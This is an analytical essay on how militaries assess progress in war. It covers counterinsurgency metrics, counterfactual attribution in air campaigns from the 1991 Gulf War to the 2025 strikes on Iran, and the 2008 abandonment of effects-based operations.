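Connable's critique goes furthest. He examined the centralised, quantitative approach in both wars and, according to Mushen and Schroden's summary, concluded that quantitative analysis is a fundamentally unsound basis for gauging progress in a counterinsurgency, because the conflict is a social one. According to Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), a notice of the book, he thought that attempts to cope with the chaos of such wars had come to rely too heavily on aggregated quantitative data. On this view, an attack in one valley may be part of a feud over water and an attack in the next may be the start of an offensive, so a combined count does not describe what is happening in either valley.

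In a related argument, Downes-Martin said that assessors in Afghanistan had no tested theory for turning their numbers into the probability that a district would stay stable once coalition troops left. He compared them to Robert Norton, an early seventeenth-century gunner who could measure the weight of a ball, the amount of powder and the angle of the barrel, but could not calculate where the shot would land because Newton had not yet published his laws of motion. Norton had to use his measurements to inform his judgement, and the judgement of gunners at the time was more accurate than the published tables, which were precise but wrong.

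The case for aggregation is that someone has to make decisions about the whole war. Afghanistan had about 400 districts. A three-page monthly report on each would give a commander 1,200 pages to read every month, and he would still have to decide which province should get the next battalion. The National Interest's *David Petraeus and the Afghanistan Report Card* accepts much of Downes-Martin's criticism, but argues that a headquarters needs methodical efforts to combine local military perspectives into a view of the whole, while staying aware of the dangers. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Embracing the Fog of War*, a review of Connable's book, also identifies transparency to taxpayers as one of the two main purposes of war assessment, and few taxpayers will read 400 district reports even if the military releases them.

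Thomas Thayer ran the Pentagon office that analysed the Vietnam data. His reports combined body counts and hamlet scores with other evidence, some of it qualitative, to look for patterns across the country. He later admitted many faults in the data and the analysis, but still believed that the methods could work. Schroden, despite his criticism, had also used numbers himself. In western Iraq he tracked the ratio of attacks that friendly forces started to attacks that insurgents started, and commanders there found it useful. He chose this ratio because one theory of counterinsurgency holds that the initiative is among the few advantages a weaker force has.

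Large wars need aggregation, as the defence holds, but it need not take the form of averages. A headquarters can count the districts at each grade, name those that changed and explain why. It can also report how many people live in places where the police do not go out at night. These summaries still leave out a great deal, but a reader can trace them back to particular places. With the 2009 roll-up, a commander who disliked a province's score of 3.4 could not easily find out what had produced it.

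War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?* raises the possibility that its title question has no factual answer, because the outcome depends on choices that enemies and civilians have not yet made. That seems true of who will win, but it is less true of whether police are present in a district or whether insurgents are collecting taxes there, and most of an assessor's work is closer to those questions.

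### Remedies and the evidence for them

Schroden and Connable both wanted written assessments in place of charts. They had in mind something like a research paper, in which the assessor argues that an objective is or is not getting closer and cites facts and figures in support. Schroden specified that neither of them meant written opinion. Connable's version, which he called contextual assessment, was meant to keep the local circumstances that are lost in a central roll-up. In writing, an assessor has to state connections that he could skip by marking a green circle on a chart. But written assessments take longer to produce and read, and a skilful writer can select his evidence just as a commander can select his metrics.

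Another remedy keeps the ratings but defines them in words. In 2007 the coalition headquarters in western Iraq defined several levels for each area it assessed, such as security, governance and the rule of law, and rated the main towns against them. For policing, level 2 might mean that officers stay in their station, and level 3 that they patrol by day. A working group from across the staff met every week to debate the ratings and reported them directly to the commanding general. With defined levels, two assessors are less likely to mean different things by a 3, and the commander can see what has changed when a rating moves. The ratings are still ordinal, so the staff should not average them.

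Writing down a theory of change, which explains why the actions should work, helps a staff choose what data to collect. Downes-Martin's method was to take each requirement in the plan, ask why it was important, and ask the same about each answer until the chain reached the end state. If the government's tax base was one of the links, the staff would look at how much tax it raised, how much officials stole and how much people avoided paying. The written chain also gives the staff a reason to refuse metrics that other people propose. At a meeting in Washington in 2010, somebody proposed child mortality as a measure because Afghan families care about their children. The officers present had no good answer because they had never worked out how any of their metrics served their objectives.

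Downes-Martin also proposed looking deliberately for bad news. He thought officers learn to be optimistic because they have to lead people, and that they carry the habit into analysis, where it does harm. For each area, he wanted the assessor to judge how likely the conditions the coalition wants are to last if it hands over on a given date, and what the risks are. One team would make the strongest case that the handover would fail, and another the strongest case that it would succeed. A senior assessor would then decide and publish both cases with the verdict. If there was only one team, it should write the pessimistic case first. An opponent would then have to argue about the evidence, because he could no longer say the staff had ignored it.

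ISAF tried combining these ideas after Allen ordered the redesign. Its new strategic assessment answered broad questions in prose, and its campaign assessment used standards like those from western Iraq. ISAF dropped the campaign assessment in mid-2013 and cut the number of meetings. The strategic questions were still in use in 2014, with annexes full of violence statistics and polls. This is some evidence that senior officers found the written form useful, since earlier methods had not lasted past the next commander.

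It is weak evidence that the judgements were more accurate. Much of the testimony comes from Schroden, who supported the process in western Iraq, carried it to Afghanistan and helped with the redesign, as he acknowledges. The main reports were classified, so outsiders could not compare them with what happened later. At a meeting of military analysts in November 2012, about a year after the redesign began, he found that people who had worked in different wars and headquarters were similarly frustrated with the state of assessment.

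Downes-Martin's question could in principle provide a proper test, because answering it requires a forecast. A staff could estimate each district's probability of staying stable for a year after the handover, then check its forecasts against what happened, as a weather forecaster can. He pointed out in 2011 that no district had yet produced an outcome to learn from. With 400 districts, assessors would eventually have had far more cases than an analyst trying to predict one president. But districts are not independent of one another. In 2021 most of those the Afghan government still held fell to the Taliban within about four months, so a staff that had misjudged the government in Kabul would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

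## What the record in war and exercises shows

Even a forecast that comes true does not prove that an operation worked. A district may stay quiet for a year after foreign troops leave because its police are good, or because the governor has made a deal with the local insurgents. To find out what the operation contributed, an assessor has to compare two things:

effect of an action = what happened − what would have happened without it

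An analyst can observe what happened in a campaign but has to estimate what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Every claim that a campaign succeeded or failed relies on such an estimate, even if nobody has written it down.

In the airfield case, suppose the enemy made 40 attack flights a day before the raid on the runway and 15 a day in the week after it. Suppose also that the week after was cloudy, and that in earlier cloudy weeks the enemy averaged 25 flights a day. A better estimate is then that the raid stopped 10 flights a day, rather than the full drop of 25.

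Wartime analysts of merchant-ship guns could compare ships that fired with ships that did not, and the survey teams in defeated Germany could question witnesses. Assessors of later wars usually had only one enemy government to study and could not read its files.

Attribution gets harder when several pressures act at once. Suppose a president gives in to bombing combined with the threat of invasion, but would have held out against either one alone. Removing either would have changed the result, so by that reasoning each deserves all the credit. If either would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, and neither seems to deserve any. In both cases it is pointless to ask what percentage of the result came from the air force.

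### The Gulf War of 1991

After Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition bombed Iraq and its army for more than five weeks before sending in ground forces. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which the academic Eliot Cohen directed, compares what the planners wanted from each group of targets with what they seem to have got. Davis later condensed the comparison into a scorecard. These are some of the results:

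| Target | Effect wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences | Early control of the air at medium and high altitude | Achieved quickly, but guns and short-range missiles still threatened low-flying aircraft |
| Electricity | Shut down the national grid with little lasting damage | Rapid shutdown, with some unintended damage to generators |
| Oil | Cut the flow of fuel to Iraqi forces | Refining down by more than 90%, but only about a fifth of stocks at refineries and major depots destroyed |
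| Bridges | Cut supplies to the army in Kuwait | All important bridges destroyed, but the Iraqis found many ways round |
| Leadership and communications | Disrupt the government and isolate Saddam Hussein | Disruption unknown, and Saddam stayed in power |
| Nuclear programme | Destroy it for the long term | Most of it survived |

Electricity was close to an ideal target. Iraq had a small number of large power plants that it could not move, hide or easily replace, and the planners only wanted to keep them off during the war. About 280 strikes were enough, some 60 of them by Tomahawk cruise missiles. The effect is easy to attribute to the bombing because there is no other plausible explanation for most of the grid failing that month.

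Even so, the attackers did more damage than their commander wanted. *Operationalizing Effects-Based Operations* (Williams and Kendall 2004) reports that he had intended Iraq to be able to restore power soon after the war, but the target planners chose to hit the generator halls to make sure the plants stayed off until the war ended. Rebuilding was slow and expensive. A staff that measured only the share of the grid out of action would have rated these strikes among the most successful of the campaign.

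The coalition succeeded against Iraqi air defences partly by changing how their crews behaved. On the first night it sent drones towards Iraq along with missiles that home in on radar signals. Crews who switched on their radars to track the drones exposed themselves to the missiles, and crews who saw this had a good reason to leave theirs off. Aircraft can detect whether a radar is transmitting, so in this case the attackers could observe the effect of fear almost immediately.

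The oil figures are less impressive than they look because the Iraqi army could draw on its stocks and the war lasted only 43 days.

Attacks on Saddam Hussein's government were meant to disrupt it and to cut him off from his people and his army. The U.S. Air Force survey judged that damage to communications had probably prevented Baghdad from directing complex ground operations as they unfolded. But it could not estimate even roughly how far the bombing had disrupted national communications, and the links to the army in Kuwait never failed completely. Air planners had also hoped that blacking out Baghdad would make Iraqis more willing to risk a revolt, but the blackout may have had less psychological effect than they expected.

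During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition officials believed that they had destroyed most of Iraq's nuclear programme. But Iraq had been preparing for such an attack since Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. It was working on three methods of enriching uranium and had dispersed and concealed the facilities. Once the bombing started, Iraqis moved equipment and nuclear material out of the known sites, so many accurate bombs hit nearly empty buildings. By mid-1992, United Nations inspectors had found and destroyed more of the nuclear and missile programmes than the air campaign had.

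Damage reports could not have revealed this, because they cover only the sites on the target list. If planners know about a third of a programme and destroy 90 per cent of that third, they have destroyed 30 per cent of the programme, but photographs of the targets will show a 90 per cent success rate.

The coalition wanted to prevent Iraq from using chemical weapons, among other effects, and Iraq did not use them. The survey's staff thought it plausible that Saddam feared nuclear or chemical retaliation, but wrote that it was difficult to be completely certain. A few pages later, their summary table lists chemical use as "deterred" without that caveat, and Davis repeated the word in his scorecard. The staff had argued about whether to print such a table because they expected its brevity to invite misuse.

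The survey also noted that attacks worked worst against targets that could hide or adapt. Attacks tended to succeed quickly or not at all, unless they wrecked the enemy's whole industrial base. To show how much guided weapons had improved bombing, the survey picked 12 sorties that used them to attack 26 separate targets and 12 that used ordinary bombs to attack two. The sorties were real but mostly came from different days, so the comparison is an illustration, not an average. The survey acknowledged that better accuracy had done little to help planners choose the right targets.

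### Kosovo in 1999

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia because its president, Slobodan Milosevic, had refused to sign the Rambouillet Agreement. The agreement would have severely restricted Serbian forces in the province of Kosovo and put a NATO-led force there. The bombing was meant to change Milosevic's decision, which took 78 days.

*The Conflict over Kosovo* (Hosmer, 2001) examines why Milosevic gave in when he did, rather than sooner or later. Hosmer argues that Milosevic at first thought he could lose power if he gave in without a fight. He also expected the bombing to be limited, Russia to support him and voters in NATO countries to turn against the war. His forces drove some 700,000 people into Macedonia and Albania, which he thought would make the bombing look counterproductive. The expulsions instead hardened NATO's position, and Russia eventually endorsed NATO's main demands.

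NATO aimed the vast majority of its weapons at purely military targets, and Hosmer thinks those strikes put little pressure on Milosevic. The Serbs had dispersed and hidden their army, and most of its ground forces survived. He gives much more weight to attacks on electricity, bridges, factories and communications, which both soldiers and civilians used. After about a month, the public began to turn from defiance to weariness, which made concessions politically safer. When Russian and Finnish envoys presented NATO's terms on 2 June, Milosevic and his associates took them as an ultimatum and expected unrestrained bombing if they refused. A long power cut would have threatened heating in 75 per cent of Serbian homes the following winter.

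In *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate*, Byman and Waxman (2000) argue that Serbia agreed to negotiate because of the bombing combined with the threat of a ground assault, declining Russian support and the Albanian rebels of the Kosovo Liberation Army, not because of air attacks alone. Hosmer agrees about Russia but regards the invasion threat as a lesser factor, since by Western estimates NATO still needed two or three months to assemble enough troops. He does not think the rebels had an important influence on the decision.

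The two accounts are closer than they seem. Hosmer also writes that Russia abandoned Milosevic partly because it apparently believed an invasion was coming. The ground threat may therefore have mattered a good deal through its effect on Russia, even if Milosevic himself was more worried about bombers. Ranking the pressures by how much each frightened Milosevic would leave out this indirect effect.

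Hosmer, whose study the Air Force sponsored, admits that his conclusions are somewhat speculative, because he had neither Serbian government documents nor detailed oral histories from the people involved. He relied heavily on statements by Milosevic and his associates. These deserve some weight, but as a defeated leader, Milosevic had a motive to say that he gave in to save his people from annihilation rather than admit that he had misjudged Russia.

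Hosmer also found that Serbian leaders thought NATO was already attacking civilians on purpose and was free to destroy the whole country's infrastructure. NATO's commanders, meanwhile, were frustrated by how many targets their governments had refused to let them hit. Hosmer believes the war might have lasted longer if the Serbian leaders had understood how constrained the commanders felt. So NATO might not have been able to carry out the threat that probably mattered most, and a planner who had modelled the real limits on the bombing would have underestimated its effect.

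NATO dropped spans of several bridges into the Danube to slow the movement and supply of Serbian forces. Williams and Kendall judge the direct effect a success, but Hungary and Bulgaria, which had both supported the campaign, lost trade because of the wreckage. This was a failure of analysis, since neighbouring countries' use of the river was well known.

### Millennium Challenge in 2002

In an exercise, unlike a war, the organisers can restore the starting position, change one side's method and play again. The second run shows roughly what would have happened if that side had used the other method from the start.

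Joint Forces Command held its largest exercise, Millennium Challenge, in July and August 2002. It cost about $250 million, involved some 13,500 people, and combined live forces with computer simulations. The American side, Blue, used the command's new concepts, including effects-based operations and operational net assessment. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, a fictional military power in the Persian Gulf.

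In *Blink* (2005), Malcolm Gladwell describes how Blue knocked out Red's microwave towers and fibre-optic lines early in the exercise, expecting Red to switch to satellite and mobile phones, which Blue could intercept. The attack had its intended physical effect, but Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier and hid messages in the call to prayer, so Blue did not get the intelligence it had counted on.

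When Blue issued an ultimatum, Van Riper attacked first. He fired a large salvo of missiles at the approaching fleet and sent in small boats. The simulation recorded 16 American ships sunk, including an aircraft carrier, but the controllers then returned the sunken ships to the exercise.

That decision was reasonable in itself. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it made no sense to end the experiment on the first day, with nearly two weeks left. But the controllers also took away much of Red's freedom. They had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and did not let it shoot at aircraft carrying Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up command of Red in protest. In its final report, quoted by Micah Zenko in War on the Rocks in 2015, the command conceded that the constraints on Red had eventually made the outcome scripted.

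The restart could have been the most useful part of the exercise if Red had remained free. Blue could have shown whether it had learned anything, or the controllers could have given another staff the same fleet and a conventional plan. Because Red was restricted, Blue's later success was not evidence for the concepts. Van Riper's attack is not strong evidence against them either, because a traditionally commanded fleet might have been hit by the same salvo. The fairest criticism is that the command ran an expensive test and then changed it so that its own side could not lose.

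### The opening of the Iraq war in 2003

The invasion of Iraq began in March 2003 with an attempt to kill Saddam Hussein at a farm near Baghdad, but he was not there. Human Rights Watch (2003), in *Off Target*, examined 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders and found that none had killed its intended target, though some had killed civilians. The bombs generally landed where the crews aimed them, but the intelligence on the leaders' locations was unreliable.

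A much larger bombardment followed, which officials and journalists called "shock and awe". The phrase came from a 1996 book by Harlan Ullman and James Wade, who wanted to overwhelm an enemy's will to resist by acting too fast and forcefully for him to respond. The bombardment did not make the government surrender. American ground forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, so nobody can say whether continued bombing alone would have broken the government's will.

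The *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), by Kevin Woods and colleagues, drew on captured documents and interviews with senior Iraqis. Joint Forces Command sponsored the study, which found that Saddam had feared a revolt at home more than an American march on Baghdad. He left bridges standing because he expected to need them to move troops against rebels. An American staff that wanted the bridges intact, and had tried to persuade Iraqi officers not to blow them up, might easily have credited its own messages for their survival.

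Bombing did seem to affect ordinary soldiers. Republican Guard officers told the researchers that many of their men had deserted, and that the accuracy of the air attacks had frightened even units that lost little equipment. This is better evidence than attackers usually get, because it comes from the force they were trying to frighten. But American tanks were also advancing on these soldiers, and leaflets had told them to go home, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the bombing.

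Supporters and critics of effects-based operations read the campaign differently. Williams and Kendall, of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said it demonstrated that the method wins wars, although they wrote in the same paper that commanders had applied it inefficiently and ineffectively. General Mattis, in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, called precision fires alone ineffective during the "shock and awe" phase. He had led a Marine division to Baghdad and had seen how much fighting remained for the ground forces. But the coalition never used air attack alone long enough to test it, and what he saw cannot show how much harder the fighting would have been without the bombing.

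Williams and Kendall also argued that the excessive damage to power plants in 1991 had made it harder for the Americans to restore electricity in 2003. That may be true, but sanctions had limited repairs during the twelve years between, and looters stripped parts of the network after Baghdad fell. Without an estimate of the effects of sanctions and looting, nobody can say how much of the 2003 blackout the 1991 bombing caused.

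### Lebanon in 2006

On 12 July 2006, fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, crossed into Israel, killed several soldiers and captured two. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, said he wanted the soldiers back and Hezbollah driven from the border. The chief of staff, Dan Halutz, the first air force general to hold the post, relied mainly on air attack for the first weeks.

On the first night of the 2006 Lebanon war, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Hezbollah's known medium-range rocket launchers in about half an hour, after years of intelligence work to find them. But Hezbollah also had thousands of short-range rockets, many of which small crews could set up in an orchard and leave. It fired almost 4,000 rockets into Israel in 34 days, including more than 200 on the last day before the ceasefire. Israel did not get the two captured soldiers back until 2008, when Hezbollah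 handed over their bodies in an exchange.

Matt Matthews, a historian at the US Army's Combined Arms Center, blamed effects-based ideas for much of this in *We Were Caught Unprepared* (2008). By his account, their supporters in the Israeli army had come to believe that precision air attacks on critical military systems could immobilise an enemy with almost no ground troops. A new Israeli doctrine expressed such ideas in language many officers could not understand. Officers received orders to create a perception of defeat in the enemy's mind, and a brigade commander could not tell from such orders which hill to take. Mattis drew on Matthews when he dropped the concept later that year.

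In a 2008 article on the army's poor performance in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, the Israeli scholar Avi Kober also criticised its faith in air power and in fashionable American concepts. These were among many causes he listed. Others were that the government was slow to recognise that it was at war, that years of policing the Palestinian territories had eroded the army's fighting skills, and that both the generals and the politicians led badly.

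Benjamin Lambeth of RAND instead blamed mainly Israel's strategy, not air power or effects-based thinking. In *Air Operations in Israel's War Against Hezbollah* (2011), he argued that Olmert and Halutz had announced aims that no available combination of forces could achieve with the sacrifices they were willing to make. He compared the war with Israel's offensive in Gaza in the winter of 2008–09, when the government set more modest aims and the air and ground forces worked together much better.

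The Gaza comparison is useful but cannot isolate the effect of better aims, because Hamas was also a weaker opponent in a smaller territory and the Israeli army had spent two years retraining. Kober's list raises a similar difficulty for Matthews, because untrained brigades would probably have struggled even under perfectly clear orders. Matthews is most convincing on the orders themselves, since officers could testify directly that they had not understood them. The broader claim that effects-based ideas lost the war requires judging what Halutz would have done without them. A chief of staff who wanted to avoid casualties, and had a strong air force and an out-of-practice army, might have started with bombing anyway.

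The verdict also depends on when the campaign is judged. In August 2006 it looked like a failure. But that month Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said he would not have ordered the capture if he had known it would lead to such a war, and the border then stayed mostly quiet until October 2023. Lambeth took the quiet as a sign that the war had deterred Hezbollah. Hezbollah also had other reasons to leave Israel alone, since it was rearming and, from about 2012, fighting in Syria.

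### Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025

On 22 June 2025, American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Iran's uranium enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a site near Isfahan. Israel had been attacking Iran's nuclear programme for more than a week. President Donald Trump said the enrichment sites had been "obliterated".

Two days later, news organisations reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated, in a preliminary assessment, that the strikes had delayed the programme by only a few months. The agency had low confidence in the estimate. The CIA director replied that new intelligence showed severe damage and that key facilities would take years to rebuild. In early July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years.

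Much of this argument confused damage to the plants with delay to a bomb. Fordow lies deep inside a mountain, so satellite images showed the holes where the bombs went in but not the state of the centrifuges below. Even a perfect view of the hall would not have shown how long Iran needed to make a bomb. In mid-June, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is a short technical step from weapons grade. After the strikes the agency could not verify where it was. If Iran had kept the uranium and some spare centrifuges, the short and long estimates could both have been right, because it might have produced enough material for a weapon within months but taken years to replace the wrecked plants.

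Delay is also a counterfactual:

delay = date of a bomb after the strikes − date of a bomb without them

In March 2025, American intelligence agencies told Congress they judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. If its leaders had no plan to build one, there was no expected date for a bomb that the strikes in June could delay. Analysts can avoid this problem by estimating how long Iran would take once it decided to build a bomb, but that measures only what Iran is able to do. The strikes could have made a bomb slower to build and also convinced Iran's leaders that they needed one. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in early July, which made both the damage and the leaders' intentions harder to judge.

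### Physical networks and decisions

Attackers in these wars did best against physical networks with few parts, all known to the attacker and fixed in place. Iraq's power grid went down quickly, and Israel destroyed most of Hezbollah's larger launchers in one night. Iraq's nuclear equipment and Hezbollah's short-range rockets were also physical targets, but they survived because people could move or hide them.

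Attempts to change leaders' decisions did much worse. Bombing did not lead to Saddam's overthrow in 1991, and he did not surrender in 2003. Hezbollah kept firing rockets until the ceasefire. The clearest success was against Milosevic, who still held out for weeks longer than NATO had expected. Frightened soldiers and radar crews changed their behaviour more readily than their rulers did. The attackers were asking much less of a conscript, who may save his life by deserting, than of a ruler, who may lose power by giving in. Desertions and silent radars are also easier to measure than changes in a ruler's thinking.

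Hosmer compared Kosovo with five earlier cases in which air attack, or the threat of it, helped end a conflict on terms the United States could accept: Japan in 1945, Korea in 1953, Vietnam in 1973, Iraq in 1991 and the Bosnian Serbs in 1995. In each, he argues, the enemy's leaders saw that they could not win on the battlefield, get better terms by waiting or stop the bombing, and they expected future damage to hurt them more than the concessions would. The leaders settled in all six cases, so testing whether these conditions are enough would require looking for leaders who faced them and fought on.

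If Hosmer is right that leaders respond mainly to the damage they still expect, then the usual records of an air campaign, such as counts of bridges and transformers destroyed, are a poor guide to how close it is to success. Milosevic was apparently thinking about the targets that were left, and about what NATO would do to them if he refused.

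## Why Joint Forces Command dropped the concept in 2008

By 2008, American officers were drawing opposite lessons about effects-based operations (EBO) from the same wars. General James Mattis, a Marine who had taken charge of Joint Forces Command the previous November, thought the concept was doing harm. On 14 August he ended the command's support for it in a two-page memorandum to his staff, with five pages of guidance attached.

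### What Mattis ordered

Mattis wrote that the command would no longer "use, sponsor, or export" the terms and concepts of EBO, system-of-systems analysis (SoSA) or operational net assessment (ONA). The ban covered training, work on doctrine and support for officers' education. He wanted commanders to return to mission-type orders, which tell subordinates what to achieve and why but let them decide how.

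Only Mattis's own headquarters had to obey his decision to drop EBO. *More Than Just Plan, Prepare, Execute, and Assess* (Papanastasiou, 2009) explains that he could not tell a service what to put in its manuals or change the joint manuals by himself. The Joint Staff runs the process for changing joint manuals, and the services and major commands all have a say. But Mattis had a lot of influence over it. *The Assault on EBO* (2013), an Air & Space Forces Magazine article by the magazine's former editor John Correll, reports that the Joint Staff also gave him guarded support by stating that most of EBO had never entered joint doctrine.

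Mattis kept parts of the concept. He accepted that effects-based thinking had helped with targeting closed systems such as power grids, road networks and railways. Staffs could still analyse nodes to choose targets, assess progress periodically, and study a society's history, culture and politics. They could also use the word "effects" as the joint manuals did, to mean desired outcomes. He credited EBO with reviving combat assessment, which had mostly involved counting damage. He did not address NATO's version, the effects-based approach to operations (EBAO), because the alliance's policy focused more on getting military and civilian organisations to work together.

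Mattis's order was therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. This is easy to miss because he called the principles behind EBO, ONA and SoSA "fundamentally flawed" right after listing the ideas worth keeping.

### The critics he drew on

Mattis had opposed the concept for years. In 2005 Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who had commanded Red in Millennium Challenge, sent Army and Marine leaders an email calling EBO the most egregious of several "vacuous slogans". Mattis, who then ran concept development for the Marine Corps, replied that he disagreed with nothing in it. He had already held his verdict for three years when he presented it in 2008 as the result of "a thorough evaluation".

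Van Riper's position was more nuanced than his language. Writing in Joint Force Quarterly after the order, he distinguished three varieties of EBO and praised the one that John Warden and David Deptula had developed for the 1991 air campaign. They had made targeting officers ask how to disable a whole air-defence battery or power grid. He thought this was logical and productive, although they could just as well have called it "outcome-based". He objected far more to Joint Forces Command's attempt to plan entire operations this way. In *Military Planning Systems and Stability Operations*, Gregor (2010) reports that Van Riper considered ONA and SoSA pseudoscience, and compared SoSA to the systems analysis that Robert McNamara had imposed on the military in the 1960s. Milan Vego of the Naval War College similarly complained that putting numbers on things nobody can quantify encouraged officers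 to see war as purely a science, when it is also an art.

The most careful of the early critiques was *Chaos versus Predictability* (2004), by the Australian officers Justin Kelly and David Kilcullen. They agreed that soldiers should seek effects, and remarked that all but the most frivolous operations do. But they objected to planning around effects. They argued that nobody can reliably predict how a foreign government or society will respond to an action, and that a democracy cannot decide on a coherent set of actions anyway. Ministries disagree, allies want different things, and opponents at home criticise the war in public, so the enemy receives several messages at once.

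The second objection is more original, because most of the debate was about whether planners could understand the enemy. Even if McNamara's staff had understood North Vietnam perfectly, they would not have known what Congress would tolerate in 1968. In Somalia in 1993, American forces held back at first to show restraint. Kelly and Kilcullen write that the clan leader Mohammed Farah Aideed took this as fear of casualties, and that this was part of why he later fought them in the streets of Mogadishu.

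Their example of the Dardanelles in 1915 is less convincing. British leaders hoped that warships would silence the Turkish forts, break through and bombard Constantinople. Turkey would then leave the war, the Balkan states would change their allegiances, and Austria-Hungary would turn away from Germany to deal with them. The plan depended on a long series of steps, but it failed at the forts, so the campaign never tested the predictions about governments. Kelly and Kilcullen admit that the tactical reasons for this failure had little to do with effects-based thinking.

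Mattis borrowed from this article and made its argument harsher. He attributed to Clausewitz a sentence saying that chance, uncertainty and friction make even the first consequences of military action "highly conjectural", but Kelly and Kilcullen wrote it, as his own endnote indicates. They then wrote that a systems approach "does not guarantee" that planners can predict second- and third-order consequences, which few advocates of EBO would have disputed. Mattis called it an illusion to think they could.

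### Prediction and knowledge

The guidance lists nine objections to EBO that Mattis attributed to the Army, the Marine Corps and other observers. His notes cite a 2007 Army doctrine update and slides from a 2005 Marine Corps conference. The list therefore records the two ground services' conclusions and includes no data.

Three of the objections are about prediction: EBO assumes more predictability than anyone can achieve, it cannot anticipate how leaders and societies will react, and it neglects human qualities such as passion and willpower. Mattis argued that every operating environment has an infinite number of variables, so nobody can scientifically predict the outcome of an action with accuracy. This argument would also rule out predictions that planners can make. A power station has endless variables, but very few of them matter once a bomb has hit the generator hall. Predictability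 depends on how many variables affect the outcome and whether planners can observe them.

Mattis partly allowed for this by exempting closed systems, but his examples fit the term badly. Few road networks are closed in Davis's sense of being unable to draw on outside resources, and in 1991 the Iraqis found ways round their broken bridges, so the effects of attacking infrastructure can be hard to predict. Planners can sometimes predict how people will respond, as when Iraqi radar crews switched off their sets much as the planners had hoped.

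The objection is much stronger when applied to rulers, as NATO's misjudgement of Milosevic had shown. Defenders of EBO answered that they had never promised certainty. Carpenter and Andrews (2009), in *Combat Proven*, quoted the Air Force's April 2007 manual, which describes war as a clash of complex adaptive systems and cause and effect as often hard to trace. Mattis's charge, as he worded it, does not apply to a planner who offers odds instead of certainty. But those odds may still be badly wrong, and the planner can seldom check them. Mattis would have had a stronger case if he had objected to unchecked estimates.

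The complaint about passion and willpower is hard to accept as it stands, since many EBO planners were trying to influence both. Kelly and Kilcullen made a better version of it. They thought EBO relied on the assumption that an enemy would add up the damage and stop fighting when the losses exceeded the gains, and they doubted that a movement that chose suicide bombing as its weapon would behave this way.

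Another of the nine objections is that EBO requires knowledge of the enemy that nobody can get. ONA deserved this criticism. Jeffrey Hukill, a retired lieutenant colonel who had taught Air Force doctrine, defended EBO in *Maligned and misunderstood* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009) but conceded that ONA came with a promise of near-perfect, "predictive" awareness.

Yet Mattis also wanted his officers to understand a society's economy, politics, culture and history, which is most of what the SoSA analysts were trying to collect. But he expected a commander to absorb this knowledge and exercise judgement, while the ONA staff entered it in a database and searched for nodes. He complained that EBO had given American headquarters a "counterproductive information appetite".

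A staff can limit its demand for information by asking whether a missing fact would change the decision. Planners deciding whether to bomb a railway junction need to know how much fuel the airfield has, but can ignore most of what happens in the ministry of education. People building an ONA database, however, had to start long before anyone knew which decisions it would serve, so they had no obvious point to stop. Gregor, who regretted the loss of ONA, acknowledged that people skipped defining the problem and that the first examples of SoSA were "merely collections of facts".

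### Command and language

The other five objections are about how headquarters work. Mattis wrote that EBO was too prescriptive, centralised decisions, put the staff in charge instead of the commander, failed to give subordinates clear and timely direction, and used confusing terms. The evidence for these objections is better, because officers could say whether they had understood an order or wasted their time. Israeli officers had complained of incomprehensible orders in Lebanon in 2006, and American officers told similar stories.

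Bill Moore, who had served with the American task force sent to Liberia in 2003, had high hopes for EBO until he was trained in it. In Small Wars Journal's *Assessment of Effects Based Operations (Updated)* (2008), he wrote that everyone using EBO seemed to assume their own actions had produced whatever effects they saw. He thought the Liberian operation had succeeded because its leaders gave clear tasks with clear purposes, and that it would have failed under EBO doctrine.

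Jim Daniel, a retired Army artillery officer, described a more mixed experience in *Live on, EBO* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009). At Pacific Command in 2003, staff officers were reluctant to learn the method but came to value it for rewriting war plans, when they had months to work and a large staff. Two years later he joined the effects team of the 101st Airborne Division in Iraq. The division's planners saw the team's work as a separate process alongside their own, and the two groups clashed until the team fitted its assessments into the normal planning cycle. Daniel concluded that EBO suited theatre headquarters, was difficult to use at the pace of operations in lower headquarters, and was unsuitable for a brigade.

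Much of the confusion came from adding "effect" to a vocabulary that already had "objective" and "end state". Gregor noted that an effect is supposed to be a condition that results from particular actions, but that people easily use the word for any condition they want. A staff could then argue about whether "the port is secure" was an effect, an objective or an end state without learning how to secure the port.

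The charge that EBO centralises decisions is harder to judge. Carpenter and Andrews replied that commanders in every service pull decisions upwards because modern communications let them, and because they fear the political consequences of a junior officer's mistake. They also argued that a mission-type order is itself a small example of EBO, because it sets the result and lets the subordinate choose how to achieve it. That is true of EBO as an idea, but a method that depends on a central database and on specialists to read it does tend to move decisions to the headquarters that has them, since a company commander cannot check, for example, a network map of the president's relatives.

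### The airmen's reply

Air Force writers mostly agreed that the method Mattis described was bad, but denied that it was theirs. They said Joint Forces Command had taken a sound idea about targeting and added ONA and SoSA to it. Hukill wrote that the Air Force had objected strongly, though largely in doctrine meetings and academic settings, and had won only some disclaimers in the command's handbooks. Deptula told Correll that the command's staff, dominated by ground officers, had produced a checklist with dozens of steps. These men had a stake in the dispute, but Van Riper, their fiercest opponent, also distinguished the original idea from what the command did with it.

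Hukill went further and claimed that the original concept had never promised complete knowledge or predictability. As evidence, he quoted Air Force, Army and joint manuals, mostly from 2006 to 2008. Those manuals contain many warnings about uncertainty, but they were written after years of criticism, so they are poor evidence of what people believed in the 1990s. Warden wrote in 1995 that the physical side of war was, in theory, knowable and predictable, which is at least close to the claim Hukill thought nobody had made.

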